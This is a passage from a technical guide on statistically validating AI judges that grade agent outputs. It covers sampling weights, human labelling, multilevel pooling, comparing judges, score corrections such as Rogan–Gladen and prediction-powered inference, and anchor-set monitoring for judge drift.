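If an agent nearly always succeeds, a random sample will contain too few failures to measure specificity. The team can't know which outputs are true failures until people label them, but it can oversample likely failures, including outputs that the judge marked as failures, outputs that an executable verifier rejected, and borderline cases on which two judges disagree. For each sampled output, the team records a sampling weight, the number of outputs in the cell that it represents.

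Leaving out the weights can give badly wrong results. In a hypothetical cell of 1,000 outputs, the judge passed 900 and failed 100, and people labelled 100 from each group. Each labelled output from the passed group therefore represents nine outputs, and each from the failed group represents one.

| | People: success | People: failure | Weight | Estimated successes in cell | Estimated failures in cell |
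|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 90 | 10 | 9 | 810 | 90 |
| Judge: fail | 20 | 80 | 1 | 20 | 80 |

Without the weights, the judge seems to catch 80 of 90 failures, a specificity of 89%, but with them it catches only 80 of 170, or 47%. Leaving out the weights also makes sensitivity look too low, at 82% instead of 98%. Researchers who study medical tests call this verification bias.

The weighted figure is still rough, because the estimate of 90 missed failures comes from just 10 labels. Sampling error alone means the true specificity could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. Labelling more of the outputs that the judge passed would narrow that range the most, since the missed failures are all among them.

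People should also read some outputs that no automatic check has flagged. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models showed racial bias when recommending homes to buyers. According to NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), manual audits of the raw data revealed hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

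Interesting cases picked by hand are useful for training annotators, but they don't belong in the estimates because they have no known chance of selection and so can't be weighted.

### Labelling them

The team should check the tasks and their answer keys before paying anyone to label the outputs, because an annotator who trusts a wrong key will repeat its mistakes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents. An agent that solved a task and was confident about it could still be marked as failing because the answer key was wrong, which made the agent look overconfident. When the researchers used only a verified subset of the tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success.

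Next, annotators try out the grading criteria on a small pilot batch. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues described criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but change their minds about the criteria as they grade. An annotator might decide only on the tenth transcript that an agent should fail if it books the right flight without asking about luggage. If the first nine labels stay as they are, the sample mixes two standards. It is safer to revise the criteria during the pilot, then label the whole main sample under one fixed, numbered version.

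Annotators should not see the judge's verdict, the agent's name or the date of the run. In the first government exercise, they could see the verdict. They need the transcript and evidence that shows whether the agent completed the task, such as the finished files or the state of the app.

The best annotators are native speakers who know the field. A Swahili speaker with no accounting experience may miss an error in an invoice, while an accountant who reads a machine translation may miss a problem with the wording. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, a speaker and a specialist can grade the output together, although each label then takes two people's time.

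A second person then independently labels part of the sample, perhaps a randomly chosen fifth. This shows how closely people agree, and so how much agreement to expect from the judge. A fifth of a 49-output cell is only about 10 outputs, which gives a margin of error of around 22 percentage points. These labels can be used to estimate human agreement for a whole language or domain, but a team that wants a figure for one small cell should have every output in it labelled twice.

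When two annotators disagree, a third person decides the label and records the reason. If an annotator simply made a mistake, correcting the label is enough. If the criterion was unclear, the team has to clarify it and relabel every output it affects. The team should keep the original labels, because the final ones don't show how often annotators disagreed. It should also report how many outputs in each cell annotators couldn't assess, since leaving out hard cases can make a judge look better.

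Labels that a team has used to improve its judge are no longer a fair test of it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guidance tells evaluators to adjust prompts and other settings on data that they don't use for their final results. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With that split, a final test of 196 labels would require between 653 and 980 labels in total. But the guidance adds that the size of the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage, so one modest tuning set shared across cells may be enough.

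### What coverage costs

The number of labels in a cell depends on the expected agreement p and the acceptable margin of error d:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the judge agrees with people about 85% of the time, estimating that figure to within 5 points takes 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196 labels. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 49. A team that doesn't know what agreement to expect can assume 50%, the rate that requires the most labels, which raises the number needed for the 5-point margin from 196 to 385.

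With nine languages and four domains, there are 36 cells. The table assumes that a transcript takes 15 minutes to label.

| Margin of error in each cell | Labels per cell | Labels for 36 cells | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 196 | 7,056 | 1,764 |
| 10 points | 49 | 1,764 | 441 |

Labelling a fifth of the outputs twice adds another fifth to the cost, before any time spent on disputes.

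These numbers are for overall agreement. To estimate a specificity near 85% to within 5 points, the team needs 196 true failures in each cell. If it samples at random, it has to label about 392 outputs when the agent fails half the time and 1,960 when the agent fails a tenth of the time. Oversampling likely failures can reduce the number, but as the weighted example showed, the team still has to look for failures among the outputs the grader passed.

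Few teams can pay for 196 labels in every cell. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French national institute's advice for evaluators with limited resources, which is to work out which decision the results will inform and begin with lightweight tests. A team could apply this to labelling by collecting 49 labels in each of the 36 cells, then 147 more in each of the six cells where a wrong score would matter most. This takes 2,646 labels instead of 7,056.

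If the team instead chooses the six cells with the lowest agreement, some will have been picked because they by chance had low agreement in the first batch. The second batch gives a fairer estimate for those cells.

### Pooling cells with a multilevel model

A multilevel model can make small samples more informative by using the labels from all the cells to help estimate each one. A simple version is

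log-odds of agreement = overall average + language effect + domain effect + effect of that particular combination

The model uses log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, to keep its predictions between 0% and 100%. It assumes that each group of effects follows a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Its estimate for a cell falls between the cell's own result and the value predicted from the other cells.

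This simplified example uses plain percentages and omits separate language and domain effects. Suppose that agreement averages 85% across the cells and that the cells' true agreement rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a cell with 49 labels, sampling error also has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the model gives roughly equal weight to the cell's own result and the average. If the judge agreed with people on 71% of the labelled outputs in that cell, the model would estimate a true rate of about 78%. The margin of error would shrink from 10 points to 7, which would take about 100 labels if the estimate used only the cell's own result.

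*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied statistical models of this family to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual. When the statistical model suited the data, its accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower margins of error. The report studied how accurately language models answer questions, so it supports the general method but does not show how well the method suits agreement between judges and people.

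NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, also describes how the method can separate variation between repeated attempts at the same question from variation between questions. Language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table questions, their results varied less between repeated attempts but more between questions. If a judge grades each labelled output several times, the same analysis could show whether the judge keeps making mistakes on the same outputs.

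The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them against the data. The main concern here is the assumption that no cell is very different from the rest. With the weights in the example, the model would estimate agreement at about 73% on average for a cell whose true agreement was 60%, partly hiding the problem the team was looking for.

Leaving out the last term, the effect of the particular combination, would be even riskier, because the model would then assume that domains differ in difficulty in the same way in every language. In the agent exercise, the larger judge did worse on leaks than on fraud in most languages but not in Hindi. Teams that pool their cells should publish each cell's raw rate beside the pooled estimate, and collect a full set of labels where an error would have serious consequences.

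### Comparing two judges on the same outputs

Choosing between an old judge and a new one takes fewer human labels if both grade the same outputs. Some outputs are hard for any judge, and with separate samples one judge may get more of them by chance. Labels collected to check the old judge can also be reused for the new one, because they describe the agent's output and don't depend on which judge graded it.

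Here are invented results for 200 labelled outputs:

| | New judge right | New judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge right | 154 | 6 | 160 |
| Old judge wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The old judge agrees with people 80% of the time and the new one 87%. McNemar's test compares the same two counts that Yang and colleagues used: the outputs that only the new judge got right (20) and those that only the old one did (6). The test statistic is

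(20 − 6)² / (20 + 6) = 7.5

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this is good evidence that the new judge is more accurate.

Suppose instead that each judge had graded a different 200 outputs and the results were still 80% and 87%. The 7-point gap would be 1.89 times its standard error, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance, even though people had labelled 400 outputs instead of 200. Matching the precision of the shared sample would take about 437 outputs per judge, or 874 labels in total.

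The test should also be run separately on successful and failed outputs, because an overall improvement can hide new leniency. For example, the new judge might gain 18 correct verdicts and lose one on successful outputs, but gain two and lose five on failed outputs. It would be clearly better at recognising success and possibly worse at catching failure, though seven changed verdicts are too few to tell.

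Small cells have the same problem. If verdicts changed at the same rate in a cell of 49 outputs, only about six would count towards the test, and all six would have to favour the same judge for the exact version to reach significance. Testing 36 cells would also produce about two false alarms, so any surprising result needs a stricter threshold or a fresh sample. If the team oversampled some outputs, it should use the sampling weights to compare the judges, because the simple test counts every output equally.

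### When people's standards change

All these comparisons treat the human labels as a fixed reference, but people can become stricter over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found strong evidence of this in votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and can pick a winner, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The study covers about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same.

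Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People's preferences between the models were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

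Replacing the annotators would probably not have helped. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But the study identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people.

Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so anyone tracking just one of those 17 could have concluded that it was getting worse. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in harshness from pairs that did not include the model being assessed, then subtracted that change from the model's results. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so nearly all of the apparent decline was shared across models.

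Visitors write their own questions, so harder questions could also explain the rise. The data included no question text, but controlling for language, difficulty and other recorded features reduced the rise only slightly. Even on easy English questions, the rise was 1.30 points a month. These voters had no written criteria, so the study can't show how much trained annotators with a fixed rubric would drift.

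The rise may also differ between languages. Among the seven most common, it ranged from 1.52 to 3.75 points a month, with English near the bottom at 1.53. Some of that spread could be chance. But if annotators' standards rise faster in one language than in another, a judge that hasn't changed will seem to become more lenient in that language.

A team can test whether annotators' standards have changed by mixing some previously labelled outputs into each new round and hiding their dates. If annotators passed 80 of 100 outputs in one language last year and pass only 70 of the same outputs now, their standard for that language has probably risen. The team then has to choose a standard. Users may have good reason to expect more than they did a year ago, but annotators should grade both years' outputs by the same standard before the team compares the scores.

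### What official guidance asks for

In guidance published in July 2026, the international network asks evaluators to validate AI judges against human judgments on a representative sample and, where possible, to use a power analysis to decide how many test items they need. It also recommends periodic human review, logs of the judge's work, and the same criteria and graders for all models, versions or points in time being compared.

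The guidance does not recommend separate validation in each language. A sample that represents a team's overall traffic could satisfy it and still contain very few outputs in the smaller languages. The guidance also does not recommend validating a judge again after an update, although evaluators cannot keep using the same judge once the provider retires it. It does not cover evaluations of agents, though the network says that many of the practices apply to them. AISI reports that the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

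The network built on an earlier American document, NIST AI 800-2, which does cover agents. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. It appears to be still a draft in early December 2026. The network's July guidance links to the January version, and NIST's latest request for comments, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns a different document. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

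NIST's announcement of AI 800-2 describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. It doesn't mention validating judges by language or repeating the validation after an update. In comments on the draft, NFHA and 17 other organisations warned that an evaluation can break when a provider withdraws the judge model. They asked NIST to require monitoring after deployment in high-stakes fields, with documented procedures for replacing a judge. For a multilingual evaluation, such a procedure could require the old and new judges to grade the same labelled outputs for every combination of language and domain while both are still available.

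## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

A team can use a human-labelled sample to measure how often a judge is wrong and correct the judge's score on unlabelled outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and prediction-powered inference uses the average difference between the human and judge verdicts.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the judge's pass rate p, where q is the true pass rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity:

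p = q·Se + (1 − q)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain q gives

p = q(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 gives the correction:

q = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In language B of the running example, the judge passes 62.5% of outputs, but the true pass rate is 50%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 in both languages, but its specificity is 0.70 in B and 0.90 in A.

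- With B's specificity: (0.625 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.325 / 0.65 = 50%
- With A's specificity: (0.625 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.525 / 0.85 = 61.8%

A's error rates remove less than one point of a 12.5-point error, and readers may trust the result more because someone has "corrected" it.

An old correction can fail in the same way. In an earlier example, an update changed the judge's specificity to 0.80 in both languages, so the agent scored 57.5% in each. Correcting these scores with the error rates from before the update would give 55.9% for A and 42.3% for B. The agent is equally good in both languages, so the correction would create a false gap that was absent from the raw scores.

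Even the direction of a judge's errors can change. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested judges on 120 labelled runs from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Adding the policy document to the prompt made the strongest judge too strict but did not change a weaker one. Correcting for leniency would make the scores of a judge that has become too strict even less accurate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* argues that reusing a judge's error rates for several agents needs a justification. It recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Se + Sp − 1) with a confidence interval, and the difference in that figure between the models being compared. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, one shared correction is hard to defend.

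Error rates may also vary within a cell, for example between short and long answers. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a different estimator, with a version for such groups. Each extra group needs enough labels of its own.

### Why the correction can be unstable

The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, which magnifies any error in the numerator. In B, a one-point error in the judge's pass rate moves the corrected rate by about 1.5 points. If Se + Sp were 1.1, the same error would move the corrected rate by 10 points. For Llama 3.3 judging research proposals under the standard prompt, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 5.4%, the change would be about 18.5 points.

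When Se + Sp equals 1, the judge passes failures at the same rate as successes. Its score then carries no information about the true pass rate, and the formula divides by zero.

Sampling error can also produce impossible corrected rates. The judge in B would pass about 30% of outputs even if every one were a failure. If it passed only 25% of a small batch, the corrected rate would be −7.7%, which Lee and colleagues' program would report as 0.

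The team doesn't know Se and Sp exactly either, because it estimates them from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues therefore include three sources of uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + q²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, m₀ is the number of human-labelled failures, and m₁ is the number of human-labelled successes. The published interval also includes a small adjustment for small samples, which the examples below leave out.

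Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs in B, and people label another 200, half of them successes. The 95% margin of error for the corrected success rate is ±8.9 points. A team that treated the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) as exact would report ±4.6 points, about half the real margin.

If the 200 labelled outputs are a random sample, the team could ignore the judge and report the share that people passed. That estimate would have a margin of 6.9 points, so in B the corrected score is less precise than the labels alone. In A, where the judge is better, the corrected score has a margin of 5.6 points with the same number of labels.

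Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone, assuming the judge can grade an almost unlimited number of outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

They also propose a rule for dividing the labels between successes and failures after a small pilot. In B, the rule would assign about 119 labels to failures and 81 to successes, which would reduce the margin only from 8.9 to 8.6 points. That gain may not justify the work of finding the extra failures.

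### How the correction performed in tests

Lee and colleagues first tested the correction on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels per simulation. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few pass rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

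They then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often each of six older chatbots beat its opponents. GPT-4.1 Mini judged the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 trials, they estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the votes and tested the correction on the other 90%. The correction reduced the average bias for all six chatbots, and its intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

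But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. The two best chatbots had win rates of 85% and 79%, so intervals that wide could not reliably separate them.

The correction could even make a good ranking worse. The table shows how often three other judges put all six chatbots in the right order.

| Judge | Share of votes used to estimate error rates | Right order, raw scores | Right order, corrected scores |
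|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores ranked the chatbots correctly in most trials, so a correction based on few labels mainly added noise, but it helped when there were more labels. The raw scores probably did worse in that last test because it left fewer votes for ranking the chatbots.

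Lee and colleagues also checked whether correcting the scores of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was worthwhile. On Chatbot Arena comparisons involving one of the chatbots, no judge was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1 Mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. Whether a judge reduces the number of human labels needed therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

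In all these trials, the labels came from the same pool of data as the test. The results support the arithmetic of the correction, but they don't show how well it works after an update or in a new language.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. For a judge's pass rate, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, it is

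estimated pass rate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge in B passes 625 of 1,000 unlabelled outputs. In a random sample of 200 more outputs from the same language and month, people pass 100 and the judge passes 125. The average difference, human minus judge, is (100 − 125)/200, or −12.5 percentage points, so the estimated pass rate is 62.5% − 12.5% = 50%.

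To find the margin of error, the team needs the variance of the judge's verdicts (0.234) and the variance of the differences between those verdicts and the human labels (0.159). The differences vary because the judge wrongly passed 30 of the 200 outputs and wrongly failed five.

1.96 × √(0.234/1000 + 0.159/200) = 0.063

Prediction-powered inference has a margin of error of 6.3 points, compared with 8.9 for Rogan–Gladen and 6.9 for the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two corrections in large samples, if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the set being scored.

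With an inaccurate judge, though, the plain version can be less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimated pass rate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the plain version, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The best value in the B example is about 0.58, which reduces the margin to 5.5 points. The team estimates λ from its data, so a judge whose verdicts are nearly useless gets a weight near zero.

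The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. A sample from another language or month can break this assumption. The table continues the B example, and every estimate in it uses outdated or borrowed error measurements.

| What is wrong with the labelled sample | True pass rate | Prediction-powered estimate | Rogan–Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
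| It comes from language A | 50% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| It comes from B last month, and the agent has since improved from 50% to 70% | 70% | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| It comes from B last month, and an update has since raised the judge's specificity from 0.70 to 0.80 | 50% | 45.0% | 42.3% |

When the agent improves, there are fewer failures for the judge to pass by mistake. Last month's average difference between the judge's scores and the human labels is then too large a correction, and prediction-powered inference that uses it reports a real 20-point improvement as only 13 points. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this bias because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same.

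A team that labels a fresh random sample each time will usually get a more precise estimate from prediction-powered inference. If it has to reuse old labels, Rogan–Gladen is safer, but it can still go wrong if a new version of the agent makes mistakes that the judge catches less often. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result can fail if something like the length or style of the answers affects the judge.

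Neither correction remains valid after the judge changes unless the updated judge grades the labelled outputs again. The team can only respond if it knows the judge has changed, so Li proposes having the current judge re-score a fixed human-labelled set at regular intervals.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any such correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed, compared with using human labels alone. Having the judge grade more outputs does not raise this limit.

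The limit comes from the correlation ρ between the human and judge verdicts. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased method multiplies the value of the human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

In language A, the judge agrees with people on 92.5% of outputs and the agent succeeds on only 50%, so the limit of two does not apply, and the label-saving factor is about 3.6. If the agent's pass rate rose to 95%, the judge's agreement would be 94.75%, just below the pass rate, and the factor would drop to about 1.7. Slightly more than half of the judge's "fail" verdicts would then be wrong, because real failures would be so rare. Judges therefore tend to save fewer labels as agents get better.

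A judge can agree with people on most outputs and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a judge that passed a random 95% of outputs would agree with people on 90.5% of them, but its verdicts would not reduce that number because they are unrelated to which outputs succeeded.

The proof covers pass/fail grades, unbiased estimates and labels drawn uniformly at random. It treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which outputs are hard for it to grade. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could raise the limit from two to four. Such a judge is most likely when checking the work is much easier than doing it. Checking whether a spreadsheet contains formulas, for instance, takes less skill than building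 a merger model.

In tests on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answers helped a little, and raised the factor slightly above two for Llama 3 70B as well. Sampling separately from different groups of questions rarely gave more than a factor of two over human labels collected in the same way. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the agent, so a better judge can exceed the limit only if agents have improved less.

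For a team with many cells, the reduction in labelling is useful but modest. Estimating an 85% pass rate to within 5 points takes about 196 human labels. A judge that agrees with people no more than 85% of the time could reduce that to 98 at best, and the team would still need that many in every cell.

### Checking a judge without labels

Even 98 labels may be hard to get for some languages. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (De Wynter, 2026) proposes a way to test a judge without any labels. The method assumes that the correct verdict follows from a rubric of yes/no criteria and a rule for combining them, such as passing an answer only if it meets every criterion.

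For each output, the judge gives a verdict and produces a similar example that should get the same verdict for the same reasons. Once the judge has committed to its example, a separate checker picks one of two challenges at random. One compares the output and the example criterion by criterion, splitting compound criteria into their parts. The other checks that the rubric as a whole gives the same results for both. The judge must pass several rounds in a row, and its success rate is the share of outputs on which it does so.

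De Wynter argues that a judge that can't determine the right verdict has a one-in-four chance of surviving each round, or 1 in 64 over three rounds. These figures look too low, because De Wynter also says that such a judge can prepare an example that passes one of the challenges, and the checker picks that challenge half the time. The chance of surviving would then be at least one in two per round, or 1 in 8 over three.

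The main test used West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers and very little labelled data. Professional translators put 1,015 prompts and GPT-4o's answers into West Frisian, and four native speakers annotated them. GPT-4.1 was both judge and checker, with a different prompt for each role. Using the right rubric, it had a success rate of 86% to 88%. Its success rate was about 1% in a second condition, where the correct verdicts followed a different rubric that, for example, required answers in Dutch. A small Qwen 2.5 model with no known ability in West Frisian had a success rate of only about 35%, even with the right rubric.

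The method can therefore reveal when a task is far beyond a judge's ability. Simpler signals may sometimes reveal this too. For example, agreement among three judges fell from a kappa of 0.39 with the right rubric to 0 in the second condition.

A high success rate is much weaker evidence that a judge is accurate. GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on only 76.3% of answers with the right rubric, about 10 points below its success rate. The test also relied on some labels, because de Wynter had used labelled West Frisian data to choose the prompts. And when the same model is both judge and checker, it may misread a sentence the same way in both roles and approve its own mistake.

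The method also depends on the rubric. De Wynter warns that a poor rubric can create misplaced confidence, and users may have to guess the right criteria or how to combine them. In a language with no labels, a low success rate is a good reason to reject a judge before paying annotators. If the rate is high, a team still needs human labels to correct the judge's scores, because the rate doesn't measure the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

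## Telling a changed judge from a changed agent with an anchor set

Li's *Who Drifted* uses an anchor set to tell whether a falling score comes from the agent or the judge. The anchor set is a fixed sample of human-labelled outputs that the current judge rescores at intervals. Changes to the agent can't alter these outputs, so if their scores shift, the judge must be the cause.

### Betting that the judge has changed

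Li's setup has two monitors. The main monitor looks for falling quality in new outputs. A cheap judge scores all of them, an expensive judge scores a random 30%, and the monitor combines the two by prediction-powered inference. The anchor monitor checks the expensive judge:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 outputs with human scores and freezes both.
2. The judge scores all 200, and the team records the usual gap, which is the average of the judge's score minus the human score.
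3. After every fifth new output, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
4. A program places an imaginary bet that the gap has changed, and updates its winnings after each anchor.
5. If the winnings reach a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

The program starts with one unit of money. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, each new anchor score multiplies the money by

1 + stake × (usual gap − new gap)

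This bet makes money if the judge has become stricter, and a second bet, with the sign reversed, makes money if the judge has become more lenient. The program sets each stake before it reads the new score, and keeps the stake small enough that the money can't fall below zero. In this invented example, the usual gap is 0 and the stake stays at 0.8.

| Anchor | Human score | Judge's new score | Multiplier | Money |
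|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.34 |

If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so gains and losses balance on average. If it has become stricter, the money tends to grow. The running total is an e-process, which *Betting on Bets* (2026) defines as a quantity that never goes below zero and, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the observer stops.

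Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of reaching a large total by luck alone. Someone who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of doubling the money, which has at most a 1 in 2 chance of ever happening. Because the limit covers the whole run, a team can check the total after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, each repeat raises that risk.

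Five grading criteria with two directions each make ten bets. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, each bet is allowed a 0.5% risk, so the threshold is 1/0.005, or 200. Li accepted a total risk of 10%, which gives a threshold of 100. If the money grew by 5% per draw, it would reach 100 after about 94 draws and 200 after about 109.

These thresholds are cautious for a run of limited length. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a team could use a lower threshold if it fixed the length in advance, but the team might lose the guarantee if it then monitored for longer.

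### Which alarm counts

A stricter judge gives new outputs lower scores, so it can trigger the main monitor even when the agent hasn't got worse. Li therefore adds a guard window, a waiting period after a main alarm that gives the anchor monitor time to respond. Li calls the product under evaluation, here the agent, the "system".

| Main monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
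| No alarm | Alarm | Judge |
| Alarm | Alarm before the guard window ends | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm before the guard window ends | System |

The anchor monitor has to raise its alarm before the window closes. Li tested this by lowering the judge's scores by a quarter of the scale, with a window of 50 outputs. With 200 anchors and a draw every five outputs, the anchor alarm typically came 120 outputs after the change, and none of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed gave the verdict "system". With 50 anchors and a draw every 20 outputs, the alarm came after about 420 outputs, and 48 of the 60 runs wrongly gave the verdict "system".

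Checking more new outputs can make this problem worse, because the main monitor then reacts sooner to the stricter judge. A team that increases its main sample may need to score anchors more often too. A longer guard window also helps, but the team then waits longer before acting on a real decline in the agent.

### Results on replies and summaries

Li tested the method on chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset and on summaries of Reddit posts. Each run had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. The table shows how often the method gave the verdict in the second column when it used 200 anchors, a draw every five outputs and a guard window of 300.

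| What changed | Verdict counted | Replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Judge (a false alarm) | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| The product got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge got a stricter prompt | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The model change was the easier test of attribution. Flash was slightly more lenient than Pro on most criteria, and the main monitor detects only falling scores, so the change was very unlikely to produce a wrong "system" verdict.

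Under the stricter prompt, the same model had to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt. On the replies, the method gave the right verdict in 57 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. In the other 60 runs the product had also got worse, and the verdict "judge" was counted as correct in 53 of them. Li reasons that the team can't trust the main alarm until it has dealt with the judge. But a team that stops at that verdict could miss a real decline in its agent.

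A common alternative is to run a z-test on the most recent anchor scores each time a new one arrives. This raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams of replies and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. Page–Hinkley, an older change-detection method, kept false alarms low after calibration, but it detected the switch to Flash in only 8% of runs on replies and 40% on summaries.

These counts are weaker evidence about future updates than they seem. All 60 runs of a test draw on the same stored scores, so "60 of 60" means the method reliably detects one particular change of judge. Li also switched between two named models, whereas a silent update might change the judge much less.

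Detection was also slow. On replies, the alarm typically came 498 outputs after the switch to Flash and 370 after the change of prompt. A team that gets a "judge" verdict therefore has to find out when the judge changed and recheck the scores since then.

Li puts the cost at about 64% of having the expensive judge score every output. That figure excludes human labelling, which would take 50 hours for 200 anchors at 15 minutes each.

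### Changes that the anchors miss

The anchor monitor tracks an average, so it can miss a change in the judge that raises some scores and lowers others by similar amounts. Switching the judge from Pro to Flash moved the average correctness score by less than 0.01, although the two judges gave the same score to only 70% of replies. Some of those differences may be random variation.

Suppose an update lowers a pass/fail judge's sensitivity in language A from 0.95 to 0.85 and its specificity from 0.90 to 0.80. If the anchor set has equal numbers of successes and failures, the judge still passes 52.5% of anchors, but its error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. Separate bets on the anchors that people passed and the ones they failed would detect this drop in accuracy.

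The human labels in the formula are the same before and after a change, so on average they cancel out, and the alarm depends only on whether the judge's scores have moved. Li doesn't discuss this, but it means a team could watch for changes with unlabelled outputs in a language where labels are scarce. The team would still need labels to find out whether the new judge is better or worse.

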